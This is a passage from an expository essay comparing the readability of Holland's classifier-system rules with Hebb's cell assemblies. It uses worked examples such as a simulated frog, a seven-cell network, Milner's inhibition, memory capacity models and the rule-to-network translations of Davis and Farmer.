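In all these examples, the designer chose what each digit means. In Holland's full design, rules also post messages to one another, and learning determines what those messages mean, so a learned symbol need not match any category that people use. In *Learning and Programming in Classifier Systems* (1988), Richard Belew and Stephanie Forrest discussed the "incomprehensible symbols" that can result.

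Suppose two of the simulated frog's rules post the same internal message, one with the condition 1##0#0 and the other with #01##1. A person can read both conditions, but the message stands for "moving and nearby at night, or large and striped by day", a category that has no name. A third rule that posted the same message would change the category, even if the first two rules stayed the same.

The conditions also give only half of the message's role. The message works as a danger signal if the rules that respond to it make the frog jump away, and as a sign of food if they make the frog snap. To find out which, one has to follow the chain of rules to an action.

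Tags are even harder to interpret. Belew and Forrest cited David Goldberg, who could not easily identify the role of the tags learned by the learning classifier system he had built in 1983. A programmer can turn a high-level description into rules, but Belew and Forrest regarded translating a learned system back into high-level terms as an unsolved problem.

Later researchers mostly avoided the problem. Wilson removed the message list in the 1980s, and Bull notes that modern systems rarely use tags. An XCS rule goes straight from the input to an output, so there are no internal symbols to interpret. The readable multiplexer rules are therefore evidence about a simpler design than Holland's, without the internal messages that his rules could use to build new descriptions.

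The problem returns when a task requires memory. In some mazes, two places look the same but require different moves. Bull describes Lanzi and Wilson's extension of XCS, which solves such mazes by adding a few digits that rules can both set and test. As with a tag, the meaning of each added digit depends on which rules set it and which respond to it.

### How much a rule depends on the others

Even without messages, a rule's importance depends on the other rules in the population. XCS calculates a rule's fitness by comparing its accuracy with the total accuracy of its action set. If the population contains only the eight neat multiplexer rules, 001### is always the only rule in its action set, so its relative accuracy is 1. If one copy of each of the eight overlapping rules is added, 001### shares its action set on three quarters of its inputs, and its average relative accuracy falls to about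 0.58, although its condition, output and predicted reward stay the same.

A rule can have low fitness because it is inaccurate, or only because the other rules that apply in the same situations are accurate too. Similarly, the default hierarchies in Holland's system make a general rule's strength depend on the more specific rules that handle its exceptions.

### Smaller sets and pictures

The most direct response to an unreadable population is *compaction*, which removes inaccurate and redundant rules after training. For XCSF, a version of XCS that learns numerical functions, one method removes about 90% of the rules on average with little loss of accuracy. But the smaller set is a new system, and an explanation of it may be wrong about the original where the deleted rules changed the outcome of a vote.

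Learned populations can be large enough to need such treatment. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) compares ten ways of writing conditions over numerical data. On three of its datasets, the average population ranged from 245 to 1,938 rules. The number of rules depended heavily on the shape of the conditions. On one dataset, the system needed about 536 rules when each condition gave a simple range for every variable, but only 245 with bell-shaped conditions that a case could partly meet. The shorter list is not necessarily easier to read, since "between 30 and 40" is plainer than a condition that fades out gradually.

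The same work defends large populations by arguing that only the rules matching a given input take part in a decision, so a person can ignore the rest. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025) goes further and calls classifier systems highly interpretable because one can trace each prediction to specific rules. That is fair for a single decision, but in Kovacs and Kerber's random population the trace would lead to about 30 rules with different weights, and nobody would call most of them a reason for the answer.

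When a set of rules is too long to read as a list, plots can help. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes a system that divides its rules among many small submodels. Each submodel deals with one variable, so a person can plot it as a curve. On six datasets, the system had between 45 and 703 submodels, with roughly 5 to 43 rules in each. According to the paper, a population of 1,000 or more rules is not directly readable, and dividing it into submodels does not make the whole model interpretable. A person who has looked at every curve still has to work out how they combine.

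A rival system in the same comparison, SupRB-ES, selects a small final set of rules that each deal with several variables. Its final sets averaged between 5.5 and 45.7 rules, few enough to inspect one by one. The paper leaves tests with human readers for future work, so these figures measure only how much there is to read, not whether anyone understands it.

Butz and Pelikan's variant of XCS builds another kind of summary. To breed better rules, it fits a statistical network that records which digits the successful rules tend to specify together. Butz and Pelikan wrote that it had remained unclear which dependencies the network captured, so we may not be able to read the structure of the problem off it. They worked with problems as large as the 70-digit multiplexer, for which they allowed populations of 20,000 to 40,000 rules, although the neat solution has 128.

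### Rules on the four tests

A single rule can be read when its digits have known meanings. Internal messages and tags often can't be read. Even when each rule in a list of a thousand is readable, it may be hard to see that together they express an idea as simple as a majority.

Anyone who knows the condition, output, predicted reward and fitness of every rule in a trained XCS can predict its answers exactly by calculation. The same is true of a neural network whose connection strengths are known, so the calculation only counts as an explanation if a person can work out the answer from what the rules mean. A person can do that with the eight multiplexer rules, but not with 400 random rules with learned weights.

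Intervention gives a clear result only when rules don't overlap. Deleting 001### → 1 from the neat set leaves eight inputs without a rule. If the eight overlapping rules are also present, the same deletion leaves only two inputs without a rule for the correct output, so judging the rule by the damage would make it seem a quarter as important. The experimenter also has to switch off learning first, because XCS creates a new rule whenever no existing rule matches an input.

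The rules for the multiplexer cover every case, but on other problems greater coverage can require more rules. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) found that leading methods for learning if-then rules of any kind often sacrifice either coverage or a short ruleset for accuracy. Their own method aims for high coverage with few rules, and its average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of the next best method.

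## Hebb's cell assembly

The cell assembly is the unit that Donald Hebb proposed for the brain. One can recognise it only by how its cells affect each other, especially by whether they keep one another firing briefly after the stimulus has gone. Unlike a rule in a classifier system, it has no written condition that a person can read.

Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, wanted to explain thought, which he described as a process that works closely with the senses but isn't fully under their control. He found that psychological theories of his day treated the cortex either as a telephone exchange that connects the senses to the muscles or as a uniform medium in which only the overall distribution of excitation matters. Both kinds of theory seemed to imply that excitation passes promptly to the motor side, so neither explained the delay between stimulus and response that is typical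 of thinking. He needed a mechanism between these two that could stay active by itself.

### The learning postulate

Hebb's basic assumption is that if the axon (output fibre) of one neuron is close enough to a second neuron to excite it, and the first "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" the second, then the first becomes better at helping to fire it. Some growth or metabolic change in one or both neurons causes this improvement.

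People often shorten Hebb's rule to "cells that fire together wire together", which leaves out the direction. When one neuron helps cause another to fire, the connection from the first to the second gets stronger. The rule doesn't imply any change to a connection the other way. The short version also leaves out that the first neuron usually needs help from others to make the second fire. Hebb relied on work by the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó suggesting that a neuron generally fires only when two or more inputs reach it together.

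A common formula for the postulate is

change in w = η · x · y,

where w is the strength of the connection, x is 1 if the first neuron has just fired and 0 if not, y is 1 if the second neuron then fires and 0 if not, and η is a small positive number. If η is 0.1, ten such pairings add 1 to the strength. Nothing in the formula ever reduces it, and many later versions add a way for connections to weaken.

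Hebb's best guess at the mechanism was that small swellings, called synaptic knobs, grow on the axon where it touches the second cell. He admitted that there was no direct evidence for this and said that the rest of his theory depended only on the general statement.

### From scattered neurons to an assembly

Hebb applied the postulate to a puzzle about vision. The first visual area of the cortex preserves the layout of the image on the retina. Beyond it, the layout seemed to disappear, because each small region sends fibres to many places and receives fibres from many others. A shape therefore excites neurons scattered among others that play no part in seeing it. Which neurons it excites depends on chance connections, since a neuron that happens to receive fibres from two excited regions is more likely to fire than a neighbour that receives them from one. The same shape tends to excite the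 same neurons every time, but at first nothing makes them work together.

Hebb attributed this to repetition. Suppose the shape directly excites neurons P and Q. P has a weak connection to a third neuron, R, which has a weak connection to Q. Each time P helps to fire R, the connection from P to R grows. R then fires more reliably while Q is firing, so the connection from R to Q grows as well. In a large population, some of these paths lead back to where they began, so activity can circulate. Hebb compared the result to an irregular three-dimensional lattice.

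Hebb preferred a lattice to a ring because activity could last longer in it. A neuron can't fire again immediately after firing, and Lorente de Nó had stressed that activity in a short closed loop would die out within about a hundredth of a second. In a lattice, activity can take a different path while the first one recovers. Hebb drew a small net in which one pathway fires first and fourth, another second and fourteenth, and so on for fifteen steps. He thought such reverberation might often last half a second or a second. He did not derive that figure from the properties of neurons, but took it from psychologists' estimates of how long a single content of perception lasts, which his theory had to match.

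Reverberation also helped explain lasting memory. Some momentary experiences leave a permanent memory, but a structural change in the brain presumably takes time. Hebb suggested that the circulating activity preserves the memory until the connections have changed.

Hebb did not expect every member of an assembly to fire. If five pathways lead to the same point, activity in any three might be enough to keep the whole system going. It is therefore normal for some members to be silent, and brain damage might destroy some pathways without stopping the assembly.

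### Seven cells

A network of seven cells can show most of this. Assembly A consists of cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and assembly B of cells 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each cell has a connection of strength 1 to every other cell that shares an assembly with it, and at first there are no other connections. A cell fires at the next step if its total input is at least 2. In each row of the table, an experimenter holds some cells on until the network stops changing, then releases them.

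| Cells held on | Cells that fire | After release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A stays on |
| 4 | 4 | everything stops |
| 1 and 5 | all seven | all seven stay on |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | all seven | all seven stay on |

In the first row, cells 3 and 4 each receive 2 and become active. After release, every member of A receives 3 from the others, more than it needs. Cells 5, 6 and 7 receive only 1, from cell 4, and stay silent. *Ignition* is the spread of activity through an assembly until it can sustain itself, and *pattern completion* is the recovery of a whole pattern from some of its members. Because these cells do not fatigue, A would stay active forever.

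Cell 4 can't ignite either assembly on its own. It fires when A, B or both are active, so one has to look at another cell to tell which. The two assemblies can share one cell but not two. If they shared two, B's other cells would each receive an input of 2 whenever all of A was active, so A could not stay active without igniting B.

Now suppose cells 1 and 2 fire for a single step without being held on. At the next step, cells 3 and 4 fire, but cells 1 and 2 don't, because each has received an input of only 1. At the step after that, cells 1 and 2 fire again. The two pairs continue to alternate, a small version of Hebb's alternating reverberation. Only half of A fires at any step, so seeing the whole assembly requires a record of at least two steps.

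The network also tolerates some damage. If cell 3 dies, the other members of A can still receive 2 each and keep firing. If two members die, the remaining two receive only 1 each and stop.

The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem. Cells 1 and 5 belong to different assemblies, and neither could ignite its own assembly alone. Together they activate cell 4. Cells 1 and 4 then activate the rest of A, and cells 4 and 5 activate the rest of B. Once all seven cells are on, nothing in the pattern separates the two assemblies, which is one form of the binding problem.

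Learning can make the merger permanent if very weak connections between cells 1, 2 and 3 and cells 5, 6 and 7 grow stronger whenever both assemblies are on. When these connections have strength w and all of A is active, cell 5 receives 1 from cell 4 and w from each of cells 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1 + 3w. Once w reaches one third, the total reaches 2, and keeping A on also turns on B.

### Correlated neurons and single cells

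Three more cells, 8, 9 and 10, all receive the same strong signal from one light receptor and have no connections with each other. Their firing is perfectly correlated, but they are not a cell assembly, because holding cells 8 and 9 on will not activate cell 10, and all three stop when the light goes out. While the light is on, a recording of their firing could look just like that of an assembly. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to remove the stimulus or activate only some of the cells.

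Huyck and Passmore, in *A Review of Cell Assemblies*, define an assembly as a relatively small set of neurons that forms through learning and can sustain its own activity. They note that some researchers use the term for any group of neurons that jointly encode something, whether or not the activity outlasts the stimulus, but prefer to call such a group a neuronal ensemble. They estimate that an assembly has between a thousand and ten million neurons, and they suspect that the largest assemblies contain many smaller ones.

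Huyck and Passmore also reject the idea that a single neuron, often called a "grandmother cell", stands for a concept. Neurons die, and a person would lose the concept of their grandmother along with the cell. Neurons also fire spontaneously about once a second, so concepts would keep switching on and off. These are good arguments against relying on one cell, but they don't rule out a few hundred cells that all respond to grandmother and nothing else. Huyck and Passmore count such a group of duplicates as the simplest kind of population code. It could even form an assembly if its cells excited each other. But it wouldn't overlap with other groups, so a person could interpret each of its cells as easily as a single grandmother cell, which nobody can do with cell 4.

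### Changing members and trains of thought

The members of an assembly can change. As connections get stronger, the timing of the whole system shifts. Some neurons can no longer fire in time with the others and drop out, which Hebb called *fractionation*. Others that were out of time at first can now join, which he called *recruitment*. He described the change as growth, although the number of neurons need not increase. An accurate list of the neurons behind a child's perception of a triangle might therefore be wrong for the same person as an adult.

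Hebb expected assemblies to form slowly. He pointed to people born blind who gained their sight through surgery. Many could not tell a square from a circle, or could do so only by searching for corners, and some had learned nothing after as much as a year. He thought two perceptions could become associated only after each had developed its own assembly.

Associated assemblies can arouse each other in turn. Hebb called such a series a *phase sequence* and based his account of attention and thought on it. Each assembly may receive excitation from the one before it, from the senses or from both, so a train of thought can continue without a new stimulus for every step and still respond to what the person sees.

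Phase sequences make the merger problem worse. If A regularly leads to B and the two are briefly active together, then by Hebb's postulate the connections between them grow stronger. As A gets better at arousing B, the two come closer to forming one large assembly.

### The simulations of 1956

John Holland worked on cell assemblies more than twenty years before he published his first classifier system. In *An Interview with John Holland*, a 2006 conversation with Husbands, he recalled that he and his boss at IBM, Nathaniel Rochester, became interested in Hebb's theory after J. C. R. Licklider lectured on it there. They built two separate models and travelled to Montreal six or seven times to see Hebb. Holland's neural network programs ran at night on the prototype of IBM's first commercial computer, partly because such unusual programs were a good test of the machine.

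Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) presented both models in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*. They simulated an initially unorganised net of neurons on a later machine, the IBM 704, and cell assemblies formed in the net. They also observed growth and fractionation and found a plausible mechanism for short-term memory, but acknowledged that the assemblies did not yet act exactly as the theory required.

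According to later accounts, the simulated groups fell short of Hebb's assemblies mainly because their activity did not persist. Neurons in a group learned to fire together, and stimulating some of them aroused the others. This ability to complete a pattern made the groups more than correlated neurons, but their activity stopped when the outside stimulation did. Anders Lansner and Erik Fransén later obtained activity that outlasted the stimulus by modelling pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex.

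The positive results don't show that Hebb's own assumptions are enough, because the simulations also used ideas from Peter Milner, Hebb's colleague at McGill. The following year, Milner (1957) published a revised theory in *The Cell Assembly* and argued that Hebb's network could not work as described.

### Why Milner added inhibition

Hebb's neurons could only excite each other. Milner compared a network of such neurons to a nuclear reactor, in which each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions. Activity stays constant if each event causes, on average, one more. In a reactor, a rise in activity slightly lowers that average, which returns the reactor to a steady level. In Hebb's network, a rise in activity increases the average, because neurons fire more easily when they receive several inputs at once. A small increase therefore keeps growing until every neuron fires as fast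 as it can. The network's only stable states are "full on" and "full off", neither of which is an assembly.

The seven-cell network avoids this at first only because most of A is not connected to most of B, and a cortex with random connections has no such gaps.

When Hebb wrote his book, many physiologists strongly opposed the idea that one neuron could inhibit another. By 1957 they generally accepted it, and Milner built it into Hebb's theory. In his model, each firing neuron excites distant neurons and also triggers nearby inhibitory cells, which suppress its neighbours but largely spare the neuron that fired. Suppose each neuron could fire ten others if there were no inhibition. Activity spreads from one neuron to ten and then to a hundred, but more and more impulses arrive at neurons that are already inhibited. When only one impulse in ten makes a neuron fire, each neuron fires one other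 on average and the activity levels off. Inhibition then rises and falls with activity, which keeps the level steady. Milner conceded that he lacked the data to show that the quantities in a real cortex would balance this way, and assumed that they did.

Firing neurons escape most of the inhibition, so activity tends to return to the same group. As those neurons tire, the inhibition around them weakens until some of their neighbours start to fire and activity shifts to another group.

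A simplified version of this inhibition prevents the merger in the seven-cell network. Each active cell among 1, 2 and 3 subtracts 1 from the input to each of cells 5, 6 and 7, and each active cell among 5, 6 and 7 does the same to cells 1, 2 and 3. Suppose an experimenter keeps cells 1, 2 and 5 active, which would turn on all seven cells without inhibition. Cell 4 fires and then cell 3, but cells 6 and 7 stay silent. When the experimenter releases the three cells, cell 5 receives 1 from cell 4 and loses 3 through inhibition, so it stops firing and only A remains active.

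If the experimenter keeps cells 1, 2, 5 and 6 active, neither assembly has an advantage. When the experimenter releases them, every cell except 4 stops firing, and then cell 4 stops too. In Milner's larger model, activity in the cortex would not stop, because less inhibition would let rested neurons fire. Small differences between the groups could then decide which one becomes active. In both cases, inhibition keeps the assemblies separate by preventing them from being active at the same time.

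Milner also explained how A could arouse B without merging with it. He assumed that impulses which reach a neuron but fail to fire it still make it easier to fire for many seconds, an effect he called *priming*. Each time B is active, a changing fringe of extra neurons fires with it. If A regularly comes before B, neurons that A has primed keep appearing in this fringe and gradually become members of B. Later, when A fades, these neurons are among the first to fire, and they set off the rest of B. Fewer new members are needed if 5% of B's neurons can ignite it than if it takes 20%. Usually several earlier assemblies must prime B before it ignites, which Milner used to explain why people remember things better in the surroundings where they learned them.

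In this model, an assembly can be partly active even when none of its neurons is firing, because many of them may be primed. A recording of firing alone would not detect this partial activity. A later revision of Hebb's theory, *Tracing Recurrent Activity in Cognitive Elements (TRACE)*, replaces the two states, active and latent, with a series of phases, each with a different purpose.

### How many assemblies fit in one network

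Later researchers simplified assemblies enough to calculate how many a network can store. David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins proposed one such model in 1969, and Günther Palm analysed it further in 1980. Each connection is either on or off. To store an assembly, one switches on all the connections among its cells. To recall it, one activates some of its cells as a cue, and any cell with switched-on connections from every cell in the cue then fires.

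Assemblies overlap, so the connections of one can make a cell fire by mistake during the recall of another. Suppose a network of n cells stores M random assemblies and a fraction p of its connections is on. A cue of c cells wrongly activates about n · p^c cells. The number of stored assemblies is approximately

M = (n² / k²) · ln(1 / (1 − p)).

With 1,000 cells, 10 in each assembly and half the connections on, the network holds about 6,900 assemblies, and each cell belongs to about 69 of them. If all ten cells of an assembly are active, only about one cell outside it also becomes active. If just five are active, about 30 outside cells do. A partly active assembly here is a cue with members missing. To recall the whole assembly from half its cells with about one mistake, the fraction of connections that are on, p, has to fall to a quarter, which cuts the number of assemblies the network can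 hold by more than half, to about 2,900.

The physicist John Hopfield published a related model in 1982 in which patterns are dense. Every unit has the value +1 or −1. The connection between two units adds up the product of their values over all the stored patterns, so it is positive if the two usually agree. The units then update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its total input. Hopfield showed that the quantity

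E = −½ · Σ w_ij · s_i · s_j,

where s_i is the value of unit i and w_ij its connection with unit j, never increases during these updates. The network therefore always settles, often in the stored pattern closest to where it began. It then stays there until something outside disturbs it, so it has no equivalent of a phase sequence.

Statistical physicists later calculated the limit at about 0.138n random patterns, or 138 for 1,000 units. That is far below the sparse network's 6,900, consistent with Rolls and Treves's findings on sparse coding. The counts aren't fully comparable, because a random pattern over 1,000 two-valued units carries 1,000 bits, while a choice of 10 cells from 1,000 carries about 78.

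The number of active units in a Hopfield network doesn't measure how complete a pattern is, because −1 is as informative as +1. A pattern is partly present when most units, but not all, have the right values. The network doesn't always correct the remaining units. When it stores few patterns, it can also settle in a blend of three of them, in which each unit takes the value that at least two of the three share. The blend is a single stable state and not one of the stored patterns, but it agrees with each of the three on about 75% of the units, so someone who compared it with them might mistake it for three partly active memories.

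### Computing with assemblies

*Brain Computation by Assemblies of Neurons* (2020), by Christos Papadimitriou, Santosh Vempala and colleagues, treats whole assemblies as the objects of a computation. Its *assembly calculus* describes a brain as several areas of randomly connected neurons. At each step, only the k neurons with the largest inputs in each area fire. This rule stands in for inhibition and fixes the level of activity in advance, whereas Milner's network had to settle into one. When a neuron fires just after another that connects to it, that connection strengthens by a set percentage.

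The basic operation, *projection*, creates an assembly. Suppose an area has a million neurons, 1,000 of them can fire at once, and one possible connection in 100 exists. A stimulus of 1,000 neurons in another area then sends an average of 10 connections to each neuron, but by chance some neurons receive many more. The 1,000 neurons that receive the most, about 21 or more each, are the winners, and they fire. At the next step they also excite one another and other neurons in their area, so some winners change. As the stimulus repeats, the connections strengthen and the set of winners stabilizes. This is much like Hebb's argument about chance convergence, but it is now a mathematical result about random networks.

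Other operations combine assemblies. *Association* makes two assemblies in the same area share more neurons after they have been active together. *Merge* creates a new assembly in a third area, with strong connections to and from both originals. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such operations can in principle carry out any computation. One can describe such a computation by naming assemblies and operations, without mentioning individual neurons.

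Exactly k neurons fire at each step, so when an assembly is only partly active, neurons from outside it fire too. If 300 of its 1,000 members are firing, so are 700 outsiders. After enough training, the missing members receive more input than the outsiders and displace them, which completes the pattern. The limit also prevents the merger in the seven-cell network, because A and B can't both be fully active if only four of the seven cells can fire at once.

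Overlap between assemblies also carries information in this model. Two unrelated assemblies of 1,000 neurons in an area of a million share about one neuron by chance. If two assemblies share 100, that is evidence that they have been active together, although none of the shared neurons shows which of the two is active now.

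## Rules and cell assemblies compared

Holland's rules descend partly from Hebb's cell assemblies. Holland modelled Hebb's theory at IBM and visited Hebb at McGill to discuss it, then wrote a doctoral thesis, *Cycles in Logical Nets*, which he finished in 1959. He told Husbands that he had wanted to describe what changes when a network of logical elements contains feedback loops. In Hebb's theory, such loops keep an assembly active. By the time Holland wrote up the thesis, it bored him, because he had read Ronald Fisher's mathematical work on natural selection and wanted to move on to studying adaptation.

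Forrest and Mitchell explain Holland's choice of if-then rules for classifier systems partly by their popularity in AI then and partly by his early work on cell assemblies. They quote his remark, from Mitchell Waldrop's book *Complexity*, that put Hebb's view of an assembly as a simple statement: if a certain event occurs, "I will fire for a while at a high rate". They also trace the message list, the system's short-term memory, partly to Hebb and partly to AI programs whose components left results for one another on a shared "blackboard".

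Forrest and Mitchell name evolutionary biology, economics and control theory as influences alongside Hebb. Farmer (1990), in *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism*, mentions population genetics, economics and AI programs made of if-then rules, but not Hebb. This history is a reason to look for similarities between rules and assemblies, but it doesn't show that they are the same kind of part.

### One rule or a group of rules

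The analogy has two versions. In the one-rule version, each rule corresponds to an assembly. The remark in Waldrop's book supports this version, since the "event" corresponds to the rule's condition and the firing to its message. The remark's words "for a while" fit less well, because a message lasts only one cycle unless a rule posts it again. Holland came closer to sustained firing in his 1985 paper on the bucket brigade, which suggested rules that stay active throughout a plan such as "going home".

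In the group version, an assembly corresponds to several rules that are active together. Holland's 2006 paper supports this version by describing how rules linked by a tag work together somewhat like a subroutine, and how a system handles a new situation by combining rules it already has. Those passages are about rules, so the comparison with assemblies is inferred from them.

For a group of rules to be an assembly in Hebb's sense, the rules' messages must also meet one another's conditions, so that some of the rules can activate the rest. This doesn't happen when the simulated frog sees a wasp and three rules post "within reach", "flying" and "striped". Each rule responds separately to the message from the detectors, and none affects the others. They are like the three cells that fired together because they all received a signal from one light receptor, but did not form an assembly.

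| | One rule | Rules active together | Cell assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates it | a written condition | several conditions, each met separately | enough active members or outside inputs |
| Shared parts | none | a rule can belong to many groups | a cell can belong to many assemblies |
| Duration of activity | one cycle, unless a rule posts the message again | as long as the rules keep winning | perhaps half a second or a second, by Hebb's estimate |
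| What limits activity | bidding for places on the message list | bidding for places on the message list | inhibition, in Milner's version |
| Response to an incomplete input | none, if a specified digit is wrong | some rules respond and others don't | active members can arouse the rest |
| What learning changes | strength, and the stock of rules through recombination | strengths, tags and membership | connections, and membership through recruitment and fractionation |

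### Conditions and connections

A rule's condition is in one place, so anyone who knows what the digits mean can read the condition 11#0## without looking at another rule. The nearest equivalent for an assembly is the set of inputs that ignite it, which depends on all the connections among its cells.

In the seven-cell network, holding any two of cells 1 to 4 on ignites assembly A, as long as cells 5, 6 and 7 are off. In Holland's notation, with one digit for each of the four cells, this takes six conditions: 11##, 1#1#, 1##1, #11#, #1#1 and ##11. No single string of 0s, 1s and #s can express "at least two of these four", so the one-rule version can't represent even a four-cell assembly unless rules get a richer language for their conditions.

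A real assembly would be much harder to explain by its parts. Huyck and Passmore report that a neuron rarely makes three or more connections to any one other neuron, so even a single cell's "condition" is spread over many other cells.

Cell assemblies can share members, so in this respect they are more like groups of rules than single rules. Removing cell 4 takes a member from both A and B, whereas deleting one rule leaves the text of every other rule unchanged. Similarly, the "within reach" rule belongs to the groups for the fly, the caterpillar and the wasp, so deleting it would change the frog's description of all three.

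### Staying active

A rule can keep firing if its own message meets its condition. Under the bucket brigade, such a rule's bid goes back to the rule itself, so its strength stays the same unless another message is involved. Its message can then stay on the message list indefinitely without the rule helping to earn a reward.

Farmer describes a tax that slowly drains strength from rules so that useless ones don't accumulate. The tax resembles the fatigue that makes activity move from one assembly to another, but it works on a different timescale. Unlike a tired neuron, which recovers by resting, a taxed rule regains strength only by earning it.

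Competition also works differently in the two systems. Many classifier systems adjust a threshold on each cycle so that the number of active messages stays within a fixed limit. Farmer points out that this requires a calculation over the whole system, as if one special unit had connections to and from every other. Milner's inhibition is local, so the overall level of activity has to emerge from many separate effects. (The assembly calculus, with its fixed number of active neurons in each area, is closer to the message list.)

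Rules and assemblies also compete on different grounds. A rule's bid depends on its strength, which reflects past rewards, while an assembly wins by being more strongly aroused at that moment. Bids also favour specific rules, a preference with no counterpart in Hebb's or Milner's theory. Farmer doubted whether it belonged in classifier systems either. If a rule with many #s is treated as a bundle of connections, there is no obvious reason why a larger bundle should be weaker, and he reported that experiments with simplified classifier systems seemed to support his view.

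A rule and an assembly differ most in how they respond to an incomplete input. Suppose the frog's detectors miss a fly's movement and report 010011 instead of 110011. The snapping rule, 11#0##, doesn't respond, although two of its three specified digits match. A # doesn't make the rule tolerate errors in other places. In assembly A, by contrast, any two of the four members can activate the rest.

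Some later classifier systems allow another kind of partial activity. In the version that Farmer follows, each message has an intensity between 0 and 1. A new message's intensity is the sum of the intensities of the messages that led to it, each multiplied by a weight for the rule involved. If rules with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 respond to messages with intensities of 1 and 0.5, and both post the same message, its intensity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Messages can therefore be partly active, but each condition still either matches or fails. If a group of rules loses a member, as when "striped" drops off the message list, the system restores it only if it has a rule for doing so.

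### What repetition does

If the earlier chain of three rules, A, B and C, ends without a reward, C passes part of its strength to B on every run and receives nothing. After ten runs, C's strength has fallen from 100 to about 60, and the loss has begun to spread back along the chain. Under Hebb's postulate, by contrast, ten successful pairings of two neurons strengthen the connection between them whether or not a reward follows.

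So repetition alone weakens rules and strengthens assemblies. A strong rule has therefore probably been useful, or has passed messages to rules that were, while a strongly connected assembly is evidence only that its cells have often fired in the right order.

New units also arise differently. Crossover can join the condition of one rule to the message of another even if the two have never been active together. Farmer describes this in network terms, with crossover keeping one end of a connection and sometimes moving the other to a very different part of the network. Recruitment can't do this, because a neuron joins an assembly only if it already receives input from members and can fire in time with them.

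In *Is a Learning Classifier System a Type of Neural Network?*, Smith and Cribbs (1994) regard the genetic algorithm as the main difference between a classifier system and a neural network. Most researchers who combined genetic algorithms with neural networks bred whole networks and looked for the single best one. A classifier system breeds individual rules and ends with a varied population of rules that work together. Because each rule's strength depends on its own performance, there is some reason to expect the rule to make sense by itself, though the earlier results on fitness show how much that performance depends on other rules. Hebb's postulate gives no similar reason to expect a single neuron to make sense by itself.

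### Does formal equivalence make assemblies readable?

If classifier systems and neural networks are formally equivalent, there seems to be a way around all these differences. Any assembly in a neural network would have to correspond to some set of rules, and since people can read rules, reading that set should explain the assembly.

The claim of equivalence has good support. Davis (1989), in *Mapping Classifier Systems Into Neural Networks*, proved half of it by turning each rule into a small network. In this network, a *match node* detects whether a message meets the rule's condition. Each digit of the message connects to the match node with weight 1 if the condition has a 1 in that place, −1 if it has a 0, and 0 if it has a #. A unit that is always on also connects to the match node, with a weight equal to the number of digits plus one, minus the number of 1s in the condition. The match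 node switches on if its total input exceeds the number of digits plus 0.9.

For the frog's snapping rule, 11#0##, the six weights are 1, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, the constant connection has weight 6 + 1 − 2 = 5, and the threshold is 6.9.

| Message | Input from the digits | Constant | Total | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly nearby (110011) | 1 + 1 | 5 | 7 | yes |
| Bird nearby (100011) | 1 | 5 | 6 | no |
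| Fly far away (110111) | 1 + 1 − 1 | 5 | 6 | no |

A match gives a total of exactly 7, and any wrong digit leaves it at 6 or less. When the rule wins, a *post node* switches on and activates the nodes that represent its message. Each small network has one match node for the environment and one for every other rule, so five rules with six-digit messages need 60 nodes, not counting the inputs. Davis acknowledged that many of these nodes were redundant.

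The translation covers learning as well. Each small network has a strength, and the genetic algorithm recombines the weights 1, −1 and 0 as it would recombine 1s, 0s and #s. If both systems use the same random number generator, they behave identically. But the network is unusual. Its units switch abruptly between off and on, so it can't use back-propagation, the standard training method, which needs units that respond smoothly. It also follows the classifier system's schedule of bidding, posting and breeding. Davis thought the same approach would work for more elaborate classifier systems, but left open whether it would work for all of them.

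Davis gave the other half of the proof in a companion paper, *Mapping Neural Networks into Classifier Systems*, which he said used quite different techniques. Richard Belew and Michael Gherrity had already translated the operation of neural networks into classifier systems, but not how the networks learn.

The rules in Davis's network remain readable because he built it from rules and gave each one a compartment. For example, anyone who finds the weights 1, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0 can write down 11#0##. A network that has learned by itself may not have such compartments, so the argument for readable assemblies depends on the opposite translation, from networks to rules.

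### Where the rule goes in translation

Farmer's translation instead treats the possible messages as the nodes of the network and the rules as the connections between them. A rule with no #s is a single connection, and a rule with n #s in its condition stands for 2 to the power n connections of equal weight. The frog's jumping rule, 1#####, has five #s and becomes 32 connections, while the snapping rule becomes eight.

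The two translations also represent objects differently. In Davis's network, a fly is a pattern over six input units, each of which also helps represent many other objects. In Farmer's, the message for a fly, 110011, has its own node, one of a possible 64. The same classifier system can therefore be translated into a network with a distributed code or one with a local code. Both networks behave the same way, so we can't tell from their behaviour which translation shows the system's real parts.

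Farmer's example is the *exclusive-or* problem, in which the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on, like the sold-out signal for hot tea and iced coffee. He turns a standard neural network for this problem into three rules, which represent five connections. The messages 00 and 01 stand for the inputs and 11 for the output. One rule leads from either input to 10, another from either input to 11, and a third, with a negative weight, from 10 to 11. When both inputs are on, they activate 10 and 11, and 10 then switches 11 off.

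The message 10 has to stand for "both inputs are on", since otherwise a single input would also suppress the output. A reader can't tell this from the strings alone and has to work it out from the weights and from what the network is supposed to do. Farmer notes that a classifier system can solve the problem more simply with four rules, one for each combination of inputs. These rules and the set copied from the network both give the right answers, but the four rules can be read without working out what a symbol means.

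A cell assembly can also be translated into rules. In a translation of the seven-cell network, each cell has a message that means it is active. A rule with two conditions can then activate cell 1 when cells 2 and 3 are both active. Cell 1 needs three such rules, one for each pair among cells 2, 3 and 4. Cell 4 has six inputs and needs 15 rules, and each of the other cells needs three. If the message list has room for every message, these 33 rules reproduce the network step by step.

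Each of the 33 rules is clear, but none of them refers to an assembly. A is a set of 12 rules that keep one another's messages on the list, B is another set of 12, and the remaining nine activate cell 4 when one cell from each assembly is active. Those nine start the merger when an experimenter keeps cells 1 and 5 active. A reader who already knows about the assemblies can find all this in the list, but any other reader has to work it out by studying how the rules interact, just as they would with the original network. The rules also don't show what A stands for in the outside world.

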